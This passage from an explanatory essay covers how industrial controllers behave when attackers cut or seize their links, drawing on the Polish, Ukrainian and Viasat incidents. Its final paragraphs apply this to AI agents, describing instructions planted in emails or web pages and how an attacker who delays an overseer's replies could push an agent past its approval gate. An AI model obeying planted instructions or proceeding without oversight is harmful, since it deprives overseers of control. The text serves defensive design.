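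The damaged RTUs couldn't hold their last command, because some rebooted endlessly and others had lost their system files. According to CERT Polska, the RTU handles remote control and supervises the substation. The electricity passes through a transformer, which doesn't need messages from the control room to work. CERT Polska doesn't name the equipment that kept the farms generating. The most likely candidates are the controllers in the turbines and solar inverters, which it doesn't list as damaged. So the case is better evidence for independent control close to the process than for RTUs that hold their last command.

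If the farms had stopped on losing contact, the attackers could have shut them all down just by breaking their RTUs. The harm might still have been limited, because CERT Polska cites analyses indicating that the loss of all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish power system at the time.

The result also depended on what the attackers chose or managed to do. CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk. The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland's power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says* quotes researchers at the security company Dragos, who could not tell whether the attackers had tried to send operational commands or had only meant to disable communications. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults. A farm can keep generating without one of its relays, but it loses some of the local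 protection that makes it safe to run unattended.

An attack on a satellite network on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, provides more direct evidence of local control. The turbine manufacturer Enercon lost much of its remote access to 5,800 wind turbines in central Europe, totalling about 11 gigawatts of capacity. In a statement carried by the news site Evwind, Enercon said the turbines were still running in automatic mode and could regulate themselves. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Statement by a Foreign Office Spokesperson on the cyber attack* (2022) blamed Russia for the attack and confirmed that it had disrupted maintenance in Germany's wind industry.

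The turbines had lost only their connection to Enercon's service staff. Grid operators had their own access and could still reduce the turbines' output. Germany's cybersecurity agency, quoted by Euronews (2022), expected no effect on grid stability because the operators had redundant communications. The case therefore shows that turbines can run without a connection to their manufacturer, but not that a grid can safely absorb 11 gigawatts of wind power that its operators can't control.

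Running without the service link also caused more problems as time passed. When a fault stopped a turbine, Enercon could no longer reset it remotely and had to send a crew. As an invented example, if each of 5,800 turbines needed a reset every 60 days and a crew took two days to get there, there would be about 97 faults a day and about 190 turbines idle at any time, or 3 percent. If crews couldn't keep up, the number of idle turbines would grow. Evwind's *Over 95 per cent of wind turbines back online following disruption* reports that Enercon had reconnected over 95 percent of the turbines by 19 April, nearly eight weeks after the attack.

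### When attackers reach the controls

On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open circuit breakers, and about 225,000 customers lost power. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (SANS and E-ISAC, 2016) reports that at least 27 substations went offline. At the same time, the attackers disabled the devices that passed commands from the control rooms to the substations, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even if they had recovered their workstations.

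An open breaker stays open until someone or something closes it, so the attackers' last command stayed in effect after the link was lost. The companies could no longer control the equipment remotely, so people had to operate it manually on site. One company's substations were offline for three hours. Two months later, CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff, reported that all three companies were still operating under constraints.

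Automatic reverting would have been unsafe. Breakers that closed whenever they lost contact might send current into a line that a crew was repairing, or reconnect a cable that a relay had isolated because of a fault. A breaker should hold its position when the link fails, even though an attacker can exploit this, so protection against malicious commands has to come from somewhere else.

In Poland, attackers disrupted the physical process at a second, smaller heat and power plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) made the case public in August. The attackers switched several PLCs to a mode that stopped their control programs, and locked the PLCs with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system shut down. No setting for a lost link could have prevented this, because the PLCs were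 no longer running the programs that would have applied it.

Staff reset the PLCs to their factory state and reloaded the control programs from backups. According to CERT Polska, they started at about 7:30 am, roughly half an hour after the attack took effect, while the attackers were still in the network. The outage was short, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. The company had initially blamed contractors doing maintenance at the plant, but its recovery still worked because reloading a PLC is a sensible response to a contractor's mistake as well as to an attack. The recovery also deleted the PLCs' logs, which investigators later needed.

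### What each defence leaves open

CISA advises companies to plan how to run or shut down a process safely when the control system is actively working against them. Many common defences don't meet that standard by themselves.

Authentication lets a controller check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has altered it on the way. If commands and heartbeats are authenticated, an outsider with a radio can't make the pumping station accept a false target or use fake heartbeats to keep its watchdog timer from running out. The outsider can still jam the signal, and authentication doesn't protect against an intruder who controls a legitimate sender. The Ukrainian companies believed that their attackers had obtained valid credentials in advance. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) explains that the intruder in the satellite attack reached a trusted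 part of the network and sent legitimate management commands to many modems at once. An intruder in a water company's control room could also send genuine heartbeats, so the timer that should make the station revert would never run out.

SANS and E-ISAC suggest limiting how much any one workstation can do. If each of four workstations controls a quarter of the breakers, an intruder at one of them can open only that quarter. The two organizations warn that attackers may respond by bypassing the workstation and sending commands directly, so the communication path also has to verify which machine a command came from.

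A controller can also check every command, whoever sent it, against bounds stored on site. Suppose the pumping station's PLC rejects any target below 2.5 metres or above 4.6. An attacker can then reduce the town's reserve from 400 cubic metres to 250, but can't empty the tank or make it overflow. At a demand of 60 cubic metres an hour, the remaining reserve would last just over four hours if the pumps failed.

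Bounds are less useful for a breaker, which has only two positions, both normal. They also work only while the controller enforces them. Attackers who stop the PLC, as they did at the Polish plant, also stop its checks, and an intruder in the control room can change any bound that operators can change remotely.

A float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply would still work with the PLC out of action, whereas protection that shares a network with the controller can be disabled too, as the relays at the Polish farms were. But local protection responds only to dangerous physical conditions. In Ukraine, opening the breakers cut off customers' electricity but left the equipment safe, so there was nothing to trigger a relay.

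Reverting to a default removes a malicious last command when the timer runs out, but it also lets a jammer choose when the default applies. The default therefore has to be safe at any time of day or year, even if every site switches to it at once. The solar inverters that default to full power would not meet this requirement, because a jammer could lift the utility's limit at noon on a sunny day. An intruder might also change the stored default before cutting the link, so the station should accept a new default only from someone on site.

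As a compromise, the station can return to the target that was in force an hour before the link failed. This discards any command that the operators had little time to notice and correct. It also discards a genuine emergency order sent just before a storm brought down the mast, and an attacker can defeat it by sending a command and waiting more than an hour before cutting the link. The rule is most useful where operators check their sites often and rarely need to make urgent changes.

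A second channel gives overseers another way to send a stop order or correct a target. German grid operators had one in 2022 through their separate access to the turbines, but many wind farms had no backup for Enercon's service link, and Enercon began to prepare mobile-network upgrades for them. The Polish substations had backup links, but these ended at the same RTU as the main link and stopped being useful once the attackers had damaged it. A second channel therefore needs its own receiver and its own connection to the equipment, such as a relay that can cut power to the pumps.

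Every extra channel also gives attackers another way in. CERT Polska traced the attack on the smaller heat and power plant back through a wind farm and a private mobile network of the kind substations commonly use for backup communication. It recommends that companies treat such networks as untrusted and block connections between devices on them unless the devices need to connect. If the second channel at the pumping station can carry only a stop order, an intruder can't use it to set a dangerous target but can still stop the pumps. The channel therefore suits a machine that can stop safely better than it suits a town's only water supply.

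When everything else fails, people on site can take over, as they did in Ukraine and at the Polish plant. How quickly they can do so depends on how many of them there are. A water company with 500 stations and ten crews, each able to visit six stations a day, needs more than eight days to reach them all. The last station they visit must be able to run safely for that long on whatever target it has. Crews also need spare parts, clean copies of the control programs, and practice.

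The ability to run without a link also helps defenders. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies rehearse cutting off remote access quickly during an attack. A company can do this safely if its stations keep regulating by themselves. If they stop whenever the link fails, disconnecting the intruder also stops the water supply, and the operators may hesitate while the intruder sends more commands. But a station that keeps running also keeps following any malicious target it has already received, so the operators should first restore the right targets from a trusted machine or have the stations revert.

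### Attacks on learned controllers

An attacker can often find out how a PLC responds to a lost link by reading its manual. A trained policy's response is harder for both its owner and an attacker to predict, and in the dropout experiments described earlier it could vary widely between training runs. This makes an attack with a precise result harder to plan, but a company shouldn't rely on that for protection. An attacker who just wants to cause damage may not care what form it takes. One who obtains a copy of the policy can also test it in simulation, and needs to find only one harmful response to a lost link that the company hasn't fixed.

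If a company installs the same policy at every station, every station has the same weaknesses. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* likewise says that standardised configurations of ordinary field equipment across many sites can make an attack repeatable. Identical PLCs have this problem too, but an engineer can often fix a faulty program by changing a few lines and reading the revised code. A policy may need retraining and new tests. In the meantime, the company has to accept the weakness or switch every station to fixed logic. Using different policies at different stations would make an attack harder to repeat, but the company would then have to test each policy separately.

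Recovery is also harder to verify with a learned controller. A technician can read a ladder program reloaded after an attack to check for tampering, but nobody can check the millions of numbers in a neural network by reading them. The technician can only compare the network's file with a trusted copy, for example by computing a short digital fingerprint of each, so the company must keep that copy where an intruder in the control system can't alter it.

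The pumping station can remove much of this uncertainty by switching from the policy to the feedback formula whenever the link fails. A jammer can then make the station use a little more electricity, but can't exploit the policy's response to a long silence. The station might still be holding a malicious target, so it needs the same bounds and float switch as before. The switchover must also run on hardware that an intruder can't reach through the policy's network connection.

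A language-model agent usually has no formula to switch to, and its orders are harder to check than a PLC's. A PLC can compare a target of 5.4 metres with a limit, but no simple range check can determine whether "tidy up the customer records" is malicious. Authentication protects only the channel that carries orders, so it does not stop instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page. The nearest equivalent to the PLC's limit is a restriction on what the agent's account can do.

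Some companies may want to let an agent proceed if its overseer hasn't answered within, say, an hour. In the database job, anyone who could block or delay the administrator's replies for an hour could then make the deletions go ahead without approval. An attacker might do this without touching the agent. In Ukraine, attackers blocked customers' reports of a power cut by flooding the electricity company's call centre with thousands of calls. If the agent waits for a reply instead, the same delay will stall the job. For the database that is usually the better risk, because the agent can do reversible work while it waits.
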